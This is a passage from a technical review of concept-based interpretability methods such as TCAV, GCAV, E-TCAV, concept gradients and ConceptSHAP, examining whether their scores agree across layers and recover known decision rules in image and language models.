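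TCAV scores depend only on the signs of slopes, so scores at two layers can agree even if the concept vectors are inconsistent in this sense, and can disagree even if the vectors are consistent. Suppose each layer has a single activation, $f(a) = 2a + \sin(2\pi a)$ maps the earlier activation to the later one, and the logit equals the later activation. Increasing the earlier activation by 1 always increases the later one by 2, so the vectors 1 and 2 are consistent. Yet at $a=0.5$ the logit's slope is $2-2\pi$, about −4.3, at the earlier layer and positive at the later one.

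### Measuring the inconsistency

To see how far trained networks depart from the condition, Nicolson and colleagues compute the consistency error,

$$\big\|f(a+v_1) - \big(f(a)+v_2\big)\big\| ,$$

which is zero if the two steps have the same effect. They usually make each step 1% as long as the layer's average activation, so that the shifted activations stay realistic. They keep $v_1$ as an ordinary CAV and compare several choices of $v_2$.

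| Choice of $v_2$ | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Optimised: adjusted to make the error as small as possible | Lower bound |
| Ordinary CAV for the concept | The case of interest |
| Projected: $f(v_1)$, the earlier vector passed through the layers between | Zero error if the map preserves vector addition |
| CAV from two sets of random images, or a random direction | Level for unrelated vectors |

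For stripes, near the end of a ResNet-50, even the optimised vector had an error above zero, so no single vector at the later layer could reproduce the earlier vector's effect on all the images. The ordinary CAV had a larger error than the optimised vector but a smaller error than random CAVs, so vectors for the same concept at two layers are related but not equivalent. Varying the length of the later step from zero to twice its usual value didn't reduce the error much, so length is not the main cause of the mismatch.

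A nonzero error is weak evidence of a practical problem, because almost any nonlinear map produces one. The error also includes shifts that don't affect the output, so it can't predict how much the TCAV scores will differ.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) applies the same measure to a vision transformer, an image network with a different design, using the model's ten classes as concepts. The error peaked at layers 5 and 6, then fell to its lowest values in later layers. Vectors fitted to pairs of neighbouring activations on either side of the boundary between two concepts were typically more consistent than ordinary CAVs. But the formula printed in the paper makes each step as long as the average activation, a hundred times the step Nicolson and colleagues usually used, so the errors may partly reflect unrealistic activations.

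### Contradictory scores

The classes in the Elements images have written rules, which make it possible to tell which score is probably right in one case where two layers contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares", Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence at the fourth of six convolutional layers and a negative one at the fifth. Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both layers.

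The negative score fits the rule, because an object has only one shape, so making it more like a cross makes it less like a square. Each concept example for "cross" contains four crosses and therefore no solid red square, whereas about 4% of random images contain one if all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely. A neutral score would also be defensible, because a cross next to a solid red square doesn't change the label, but a positive score would not be.

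This assumes that the network follows the rule. The positive score may still accurately describe what a very small step does at that layer, as in the made-up network. Replacing a square with a cross in test images and comparing the logits would show whether the network as a whole treats crosses as evidence against the class.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer tested, but neither class appeared sensitive to stripes at earlier layers. The probes were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. If the network uses stripes to recognize tigers, it must compute them from the earlier layers, so the vectors at those layers probably miss the relevant part of the concept. But nobody knows how much this network relies on stripes, so the positive score at the last layer could be the wrong one.

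The concept "ruler" counted towards malignancy at one layer of the melanoma classifier and against it at a later one. The probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so they gave no reason to prefer either layer. At the later layer, a single vector can score only 0 or 1.

Schnoor and colleagues point out that scores are least stable for borderline concepts, so chance may explain some reversals. Nicolson and colleagues average over 30 vectors, but all 30 use the same concept examples, and noise from those examples can affect each layer differently.

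To find out how common disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues count the layers at which a concept's score is above the null score. If this is true of $K$ out of $L$ layers, the layer consistency score is

$$\left|\frac{2K}{L}-1\right| .$$

Agreement between layers is 1 if they are all on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
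|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Even split (score of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If each of eight layers fell on a random side, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers agree much more often than they would by chance. Still, an analyst who tests a single layer runs a real risk of reaching a conclusion that results from other layers would contradict.

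The measure can understate disagreement between layers. Nicolson and colleagues describe it as comparing significant scores, so it may not fall when a concept, like stripes for tigers, is significant at one layer but not at the others. It also doesn't measure how often the scores are correct. Elements has known class rules, so correct scores could be counted there, but the published figures cover only agreement between layers.

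### Testing several layers

Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors at several layers. They concentrate on layers near the output, where probes tend to be more accurate, but the best layers depend on the concept. In the melanoma classifier, probes for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, probably because these layers keep less information about position.

Testing several layers can reveal contradictory scores, as it did for "ruler", which give the analyst a reason not to draw a conclusion. Agreement between layers is much less informative, because the layers are usually tested with the same examples. If every red object in those examples is a triangle, for instance, the score for red can be wrong in the same way at every layer.

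Many of the scores for medical concepts in the melanoma classifier were consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues initially treat this consistency as a reason for more confidence, but they later reject the scores as meaningless.

### Merging the layers into one vector

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines a concept's vectors from all layers to try to remove the disagreement between layers.

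1. For each layer, an autoencoder compresses the CAV into a code of fixed length and learns to reconstruct the original direction. Vectors from layers of different sizes can then be compared.
2. Another network adjusts the codes so that those for the same concept at different layers become more similar to each other and less similar to codes for vectors from random images.
3. A fusion network combines the adjusted codes into a single global code. The decoders from the first stage turn this code back into a vector for each layer, and the analyst computes a TCAV score with each vector.

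The training objective for the third stage is

$$3\,\operatorname{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}},$$

where $s_l$ is the TCAV score at layer $l$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ penalises decoded vectors that move too far from the layer's own. Since counting signs has no useful gradient, training uses a smooth approximation that gradually becomes sharper.

The table shows the means and standard deviations of the scores across layers for the class "zebra".

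| Network | Concept | Mean before | Mean after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

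The scores clearly vary less across layers, but the objective rewards this consistency. When the researchers removed the terms that keep the codes and vectors close to the originals, the scores for stripes collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores no longer contained any information about the concept.

Even with those terms, the result depends on how the analyst weights them. In GoogLeNet, the mean score for stripes was 0.70 with the standard settings, 0.84 when the third stage weighted variance and closeness equally, and 0.51 when the second stage put more weight on aligning the layers. The network and the concept were the same each time, so at most one of these scores can be accurate.

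He and colleagues also claim that merging the vectors lowers the scores of irrelevant concepts, in which they include zigzags and dots for zebras. This happened in GoogLeNet, but in MobileNetV2 zigzags scored slightly higher than stripes both before and after merging. MobileNetV2 might really respond to zigzags, since a zebra's stripes often bend. The main experiments can't show whether it does, because they use networks trained on ordinary photographs, and nobody knows those networks' decision rules.

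Merging vectors from several layers may limit the effect of an error in one of them, but not of an error they all share. The researchers altered the images for "dotted" to make their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet resemble those for stripes. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged vector's score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49.

### Using the last layer as a proxy

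E-TCAV, by Aslam and colleagues, uses the penultimate layer in place of several layers near the output. Only a linear step follows that layer, so the gradient there is the same for every image and the analyst doesn't have to compute it for each one. This cut the running time by 13 to 32% in the researchers' tests on image networks. The researchers average the scores over 30 concept vectors and recommend computing each vector as a difference of means.

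To justify the shortcut, they measure how well the scores at an earlier layer $l$ agree with those at the penultimate layer $p$:

$$\bar A(l,p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big(1-\big|\text{TCAV}_{c,l}-\text{TCAV}_{c,p}\big|\Big),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of concepts. This equals the share of all possible thresholds at which both layers would classify a concept the same way, averaged over the concepts. Aslam and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as strong agreement. But two unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would already have an average agreement of 0.67.

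The table gives the agreement for ResNet-50 on skin lesions (ISIC) and on ImageNet, starting with the layer closest to the output.

| Layer | ISIC: difference of means | ISIC: SVM | ImageNet: difference of means | ImageNet: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4.1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

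Agreement is perfect at layer 4.2 because only averaging, which is linear, separates this layer from the penultimate one. A linear map $M$ turns the difference of means $\mu_+-\mu_-$ into $M(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, which is the difference of means at the next layer, so the two scores must be equal when they use the same examples. An SVM vector generally doesn't map to the SVM vector at the next layer, so its agreement is lower.

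In layers farther from the output, the proxy works well for the skin lesions but poorly for ImageNet, where agreement with the difference of means falls to 0.24. Distance from the output doesn't reliably predict agreement either. In another network, a DenseNet121 trained on celebrity faces from CelebA, agreement was 0.20 at the layer closest to the output and 0.999 at the layer before it.

Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for ImageNet because its scores agree better across layers. Such agreement is a poor reason to choose a fitting method, since an SVM vector can reverse a score by cancelling a nuisance feature, and it could do this at several layers at once.

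The penultimate layer may also no longer contain the concept. By that layer, a network that recognises an XOR class only needs to represent whether exactly one of the two concepts is present, so a probe there might not detect either concept separately.

In CelebA, about 99% of blond people wear no necktie. Aslam and colleagues found that the necktie concept scored 1.00 for the class "not blond" at every layer of three networks when they computed the concept vector as a difference of means. These scores match the correlation in the data, but most people who wear neckties are men, so the vector could also represent features of men's faces, and the same error could occur at every layer.

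Another of their datasets, SCDB, offered a better test. It contains generated images of geometric shapes, whose combinations define its two classes. But the researchers compared the scores for its ten concepts only between layers, not with the rule that defines the classes. So neither GCAV nor E-TCAV has passed a test against a known decision rule.

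## Do the findings hold for language models?

Most tests of TCAV against known rules use images. Text is harder to test because a word can't be changed slightly, and a layer produces many activations for one text. Researchers have used edited texts to test an adapted form of TCAV and other methods built on the same kind of vector. The methods performed poorly, but part of the failure came from the adaptations.

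### Concepts, examples and rules in text

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation for every token. To get a single activation, an analyst can average the activations over the tokens or use that of the last token before the model answers. The output can be the logit of a class or, in a model that writes text, the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, such as "True" and "False".

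Concept examples are texts that share a property, such as restaurant reviews that praise the food. The negative examples must be chosen carefully, because a review that doesn't praise the food may criticise it or not mention it. Counterfactual edits work as they do for images, except that they have to replace whole phrases.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) built such a test from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote each review to change only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, a worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or remove the mention of lobster. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers checked each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

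The researchers then trained several language models to predict a review's star rating. The main one was BERT, with five possible ratings. BERT clearly used the food and noise aspects, since changing the food from bad to good raised its predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

For a review $x$ and its edited copy $x'$, the true effect is the difference between the model's two lists of class probabilities, $p(x')-p(x)$. An explanation method $E$ has to estimate this difference without seeing the edited copy. Its error is the average distance between the estimate and the true effect over all pairs in the test set $D$:

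$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{Dist}\big(p(x')-p(x),\ E(x)\big).$$

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists and is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The second compares only their lengths, and the third, the Euclidean distance, reflects both. The table gives the errors for BERT.

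| Method | Direction | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Output on another review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Difference between average outputs with and without the change | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Regression of the output on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV, adapted | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP, adapted | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
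| CausaLM (retrains the model to forget the concept) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP (removes the concept's directions from the activations) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

TCAV estimated the direction of an effect no better than guessing, and its size worse than guessing. Looking up another review with the right aspects worked much better.

The version of TCAV in this test differs from the original in two ways. Abraham and colleagues used the conceptual sensitivity for each of the five ratings instead of counting signs. They also trained the probe to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't.

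A constructed example shows the effect of the second choice. Suppose a layer stores two numbers: whether a review mentions the food and how favourable the mention is. Reviews that praise the food are at $(1,1)$, those that criticise it are at $(1,-1)$ and those that don't mention it are at $(0,0)$. The logit for five stars has the gradient $(0,1)$. If praise and criticism are equally common, the difference of means between mention and no mention is $(1,0)$. Every sensitivity is 0, although the model relies on how favourably the review describes the food. Contrasting praise with criticism would give the vector $(0,1)$ and a sensitivity of 1.

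The adapted TCAV also doesn't account for which edit someone is making. For a review that doesn't mention the food, it gives the same estimate for adding praise as for adding criticism, although these have opposite effects. If the cosine error is 0.3 for one, it is about 1.7 for the other, and the average is 1. This probably explains why TCAV's direction error was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models, whether they predicted two, three or five classes. The three simple baselines do use the direction of the edit.

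Another likely cause of the length error is that a sensitivity describes a step of length 1 along the vector, and the method doesn't match that step to the size of a real edit. The length error is almost equal to the Euclidean error, which happens when the estimates are close to zero.

The test shows that raw sensitivities are poor estimates of an edit's effect, but it is weak evidence about a vector fitted to the contrast between praise and criticism, because the researchers did not try one.

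INLP also relies on linear probes, and it had the lowest direction error for BERT. It removes a concept, which can raise the rating of a review that criticises the food and lower the rating of one that praises it, whereas a step along one fixed vector often moves both ratings in the same direction. But INLP's direction error for GPT-2 was 1.00, so it isn't a reliable alternative.

### Longer texts from a causal model

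These results are from 2022 and cover small models and short reviews with four concepts. The 2026 benchmark LIBERTy, by Toker and colleagues, uses longer texts, averaging more than 300 words, and has seven or eight concepts to rank in each dataset. It has three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. GPT-4o writes both versions of a text from the same outline and the same invented author, without random sampling, so that the wording doesn't change by chance.

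Toker and colleagues fit concept vectors as in TCAV but evaluate them with ConceptSHAP instead of TCAV scores. ConceptSHAP, a method by Yeh and colleagues, measures how well the model performs when it uses only the parts of the activation that lie along a set of concept vectors. A concept's importance is its average contribution to that performance when it is added to sets of the other concepts.

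The researchers rank the concepts by importance and compare the ranking with the measured effects. The table gives the share of concept pairs ranked in the right order, averaged over the three models they trained for the tasks: DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Method | Workplace violence | Symptoms | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV's vectors | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
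| LEACE (removes linear information about the concept) | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| Output on another text with the desired concepts | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Output on similar texts, found with a model trained for the task | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ConceptSHAP ordered 88 of 210 pairs correctly, or 42%. The errors may come from the vectors or from the way ConceptSHAP assigns credit. It gives a concept credit for carrying information that helps to predict the label, even if the model doesn't use that information.

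LIBERTy also counts a concept's effects through other concepts, which a concept vector may rightly leave out. In the job applications, gender affects the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. If a model uses only the education section, a gender vector fitted on balanced examples could correctly have a sensitivity of 0, but the benchmark would count that as an error. A vector that had picked up education from unbalanced examples would score better.

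### Splitting a truth probe into features

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines a single probe in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model is instructed to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements, such as those about cities and inventors. The probe's vector $w$, at layer 20, separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

The researchers split the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of thousands. Here there are 16,384. Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the input. The researchers rank the features in two ways:

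$$\text{probe weight} = |w\cdot d_i|, \qquad \text{output sensitivity} = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|,$$

where $M$ is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False".

The two rankings share only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlap in the top 200 is well above the 2 or 3 features expected by chance, but the rankings still mostly disagree, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

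To find out which features matter, the researchers subtracted sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also removed the probe's whole direction.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by probe weight and strength together | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
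| 16 features with the highest probe weight | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the highest output sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The model clearly uses the probe's direction, but weight alone is not a reliable way to judge the parts of that direction. The gap narrows when the researchers rank the features on one half of the statements and test them on the other. In that test, features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily and 1.0% for random ones. Many of the features that only the probe ranks highly therefore still affect the answer.

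The weak result for output sensitivity is relevant to TCAV because TCAV also depends on slopes. Removing a feature changes $M$ by roughly the feature's strength times its slope, so removing an absent feature has no effect, even if its slope is steep. A conceptual sensitivity combines the slope with the probe's vector, which makes it closer to using both rankings than to using either alone, but it still ignores how strongly each feature is present. The study doesn't compute TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how much this would matter.

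Removing the features that were high in both rankings lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. Of its 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. This imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%) than the "False" ones (4%). These features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

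The researchers also tried logistic probes. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever the penalty on large weights, but the features with the largest weights changed. Of the top 30 in the unpenalised probe, 23 remained in the top 30 with a light penalty and only 4 with a heavy one. The researchers therefore used a kind of pattern vector instead.

These results all come from one model, one layer and one probe. A second attempt, with a probe for cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, failed at the first step because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features therefore could not show what the probe's direction does.

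### Networks trained on a game or a known process

The strictest test would use a transformer whose weights a compiler has set to run a written program. The tester would then know every intermediate quantity, where the network stores it and what it is for. A network trained on a game would give the tester some of this knowledge, because the game's rules determine what the network should track.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes of OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, were 99% accurate. The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but a black stone changes from "mine" to "yours" whenever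 the turn passes. Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from those two features. An analyst who tested only colour might wrongly conclude that the network didn't represent the state of the board.

This result concerns what the network encodes, not what it uses, which Emneby and colleagues did test in their hidden-Markov transformer.

Lee and colleagues also list concepts that don't fit a single direction. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way to the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "a day later".

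### Which failures carry over

The clearest similarity to image classifiers is that an accurate probe can give a misleading vector. This happens with the truth probe, where the penalty changes which features get most of the weight, and in the birth-year test on Llama-2-7B. Correlated concepts also cause problems in text, where Kumar and colleagues found that removing one concept damaged others that occurred with it. A single direction also fails to capture the days of the week, as it did with some image textures.

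There is much less evidence on the TCAV score itself. Abraham and colleagues used raw sensitivities instead of counting their signs, Toker and colleagues used ConceptSHAP, and the study of the truth probe has no such score. So none of the three tests whether a TCAV score reverses between layers of a language model, whether irrelevant concepts pass its significance test, or how it behaves under an OR or XOR rule. They also don't show whether TCAV's successes carry over, for instance whether it would detect a planted cue in text as it detected hospital tags in X-rays.

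## Do other concept-based methods recover known rules better?

TCAV assumes that a concept lies along a single direction, and that the analyst can name the concept and has labelled examples of it. Other methods drop one of these assumptions. Several detect concepts more accurately than a linear probe, but most of their tests compare the results with the training data instead of with what the model computes.

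### Regions instead of directions

A network can separate its classes linearly without separating a concept linearly. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with four animals. Suppose a layer puts tigers at $(1,1)$, zebras at $(-1,-1)$, lions at $(1,-1)$ and cows at $(-1,1)$. A straight line can separate any one species from the rest, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means between the two groups is $(0,0)$, so it gives no concept vector.

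Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region. They use a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is larger the closer two activations are, to measure whether an activation $a$ lies nearer to the concept examples $p_i$ or to the negative examples $q_i$:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a,p_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(a,q_i).$$

To save computation, the method fits a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The concept activation region is where this classifier detects the concept. The region can have several separate patches, such as one around the tigers and one around the zebras. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the region.

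Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs. The curved classifiers detected concepts substantially more accurately than linear probes, especially in later layers. They then compared both scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human annotations. The table gives the correlations.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
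| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR tracks the annotations much better, but this comparison tests association. TCAR's formula uses neither the model's gradients nor its output, so randomising every weight after the chosen layer would leave each score unchanged. In the four-animal example, stripes get a TCAR score of 1 for tigers whether the network recognises tigers by their stripes or by the shape of their heads.

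TCAV's lower correlations are therefore not necessarily errors. For example, TCAV gave yellow wings a high score for American crows, which don't have them. That may well come from a bad concept vector, but a feature can also raise a network's output for a class that never has it.

The same problem affects a medical example. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Their classifiers identified the standard cancer grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100% accuracy, and higher grades had higher TCAR scores for death. Doctors calculate this grade from two numbers that were among the network's inputs, and patients with higher grades die more often. The paper concludes that the network had discovered the grading system, but a layer that only passed those two numbers along could produce similar results.

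A flexible probe makes this harder to rule out because it can do some of the computation itself. In OthelloGPT, linear probes failed to detect stone colour because colour is an XOR of ownership and turn. A curved classifier can compute that XOR, so it could detect colour even in a network that never combines the two.

### Gradients of a curved concept

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, also allow curved concepts but keep the model's gradient. They make a copy of the network and train some of its layers to predict the concept. Write $g(a)$ for the copy's estimate of how much of the concept an activation $a$ contains, and $h(a)$ for the original network's output. For a small change, the shortest step in activation that raises $g$ at a rate of 1 is $\nabla g / \|\nabla g\|^2$. Multiplying this step by the gradient of the output gives the concept gradient:

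$$\text{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla g(a)\cdot\nabla h(a)}{\|\nabla g(a)\|^2}.$$

If $g$ is linear, the concept gradient has the same sign as TCAV's conceptual sensitivity but a different scale. This scale corrects the earlier ranking of two concepts, one stored as 0 or 10 and the other as 0 or 0.1. If $g$ runs from 0 to 1 for each concept, the concept gradients are 5 and 0.1, which are the true effects of switching the concepts on.

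Bai and colleagues checked the method on a small network trained to compute

$$y = 0.3633\,c_0 + 0.2271\,c_1,$$

where the concepts $c_0$ and $c_1$ are sine functions of the two inputs. The correct gradients are the two coefficients, whatever the input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer.

This is a proper test against a known dependence, provided the network learned the formula. Part of the difference may come from scale, because the sensitivity along a vector of length 1 is not in the same units as the coefficients. The remaining error is only slightly smaller than the error of about 0.0046 from answering 0.295 for both concepts on every input, which doesn't distinguish the concepts. Near the ends of the input range, $c_1$ hardly changes, and dividing by its small slope probably magnifies errors there.

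The larger test used 112 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and eye colour. Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes for each photograph and measured what share of the bird's annotated attributes were in the top 30. Concept gradients scored 98% on all three networks and TCAV scored 61 to 73%, compared with 27% for a random ranking. Bai and colleagues call the annotations the ground truth for concept importance, but an annotation only records that birds of this species have the attribute. If a network recognised cardinals by their crests alone, a correct explanation would give red wings a low score, and this test would count that as a mistake.

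Even a perfect concept model can give a gradient with the wrong sign. The earlier layer mixed a concept $s$ with brightness $d$, and the logit was $s+3d$. The function that computes $s$ exactly from that layer has the same direction as the detector, $(1,-1)$, so the concept gradient is $-1/2$, which has the wrong sign, as the detector's result did.

Bai and colleagues give a joint version that handles the concepts together. It finds the step that changes one concept while leaving the other listed concepts alone, and in this example it returns the correct values of 1 and 3. On the birds, however, it found only 31% of the annotated attributes in the top 30, so they recommend treating concepts one at a time. That is reasonable advice for matching the annotations, but the result doesn't show which version is closer to the network's behaviour.

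The copy may also predict the concept from information that the original network ignores, as Bai and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer stores the stripes concept in two entries, and the network uses only the first while the copy uses only the second. Their gradients with respect to these entries are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the concept gradient is 0 even though the network depends on stripes. To reduce this risk, Bai and colleagues use the latest layer from which the copy can still predict the concept well, since later layers have discarded more of the information the network doesn't need.

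### Concepts that nobody has to name

A list of named concepts can omit the one the network uses. In one case, analysts tested parts of the hand, but the network relied on a hospital tag. Concept discovery methods find directions in the activations automatically, and a person then names them by looking at examples.

ConceptSHAP, which LIBERTy combined with TCAV's vectors, comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. In its original form it also discovers the concepts, by looking for a complete set, one whose scores are enough to recover the model's predictions. Each concept's importance, its average contribution to sets of the others, is a Shapley value, a way of dividing credit taken from game theory. If $\eta(S)$ is the completeness of a set $S$ and there are $m$ concepts in all, the importance of concept $i$ is

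$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

This method handles XOR better than TCAV does. When all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, neither concept is useful alone but the pair is complete, so each gets an importance of 0.5. TCAV also scores each concept 0.5 for this rule, but in TCAV that score is neutral. However, if completeness depends on accuracy, the concepts get the same importance under AND as under OR, because swapping "present" with "absent" turns one rule into the other. The importance also has no sign, so it can't show whether a concept counts for or against a class.

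Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic dataset whose relevant concepts they knew in advance, and report that it found complete and interpretable concepts. As with other planted patterns, finding these concepts shows what the model relies on only if the model learned the intended rule. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) test concept discovery on artificial signals in which certain patterns define the classes. They write that there is "no direct ground truth" for what a network relies on, and explicitly assume that it relies on those patterns.

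### Measuring how unfaithful the explanations are

The last layer of most classifiers avoids that assumption, because its computation is known exactly: each logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use this to test discovered concepts. Their measure, SURF, asks whether a simple sum over the concepts reproduces the model's output. For class $i$, it computes

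$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(a;V_i),$$

where $V_i$ contains the class's concept vectors, $P_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the activation and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the explanation gives it. SURF then compares $\hat y$ with the model's logits, using the average absolute difference over all classes. It also converts both sets of logits to probabilities $\hat p$ and $p$ and computes

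$$\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Earlier measures often involved deleting a concept and recording how much the prediction changed. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete one concept without disturbing others, and that the altered activations may be unlike any real ones. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) found in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* that such scores depended on how the concept was deleted. Other measures involve training an extra network to turn the concepts back into activations, which can hide a poor explanation.

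Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures by building explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation uses the classifier's own weight vectors as concepts and their lengths as importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts too. The table shows the distance between the probabilities for a ResNet-50 that classifies objects.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
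|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Measure from ICE, another discovery method | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Measure from ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The random explanation scores far better than the perfect one on ConceptSHAP's measure. Computing this measure involves training about a million extra parameters, so the score seems to depend more on that training than on the concepts. The two older measures don't use the concepts' importances, so randomizing the importances doesn't change their scores.

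SURF passes the check, but its formula is that of a linear layer, so it had to give the perfect explanation an error of zero. The controls don't show that it ranks moderately good explanations correctly.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error in the logits | Distance between probabilities | Same top class |
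|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds activations from a few of many directions | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, with automatic image segmentation | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Splits activations into non-negative parts | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Repeats such a split through the network | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
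| ConceptSHAP | Looks for a complete set | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP do about as badly as the random explanation (0.883) on the distance between probabilities, and CDISCO does worse. Kumar and Ahuja say this is mainly because most methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other images poorly, and because most methods don't try to reproduce the logits.

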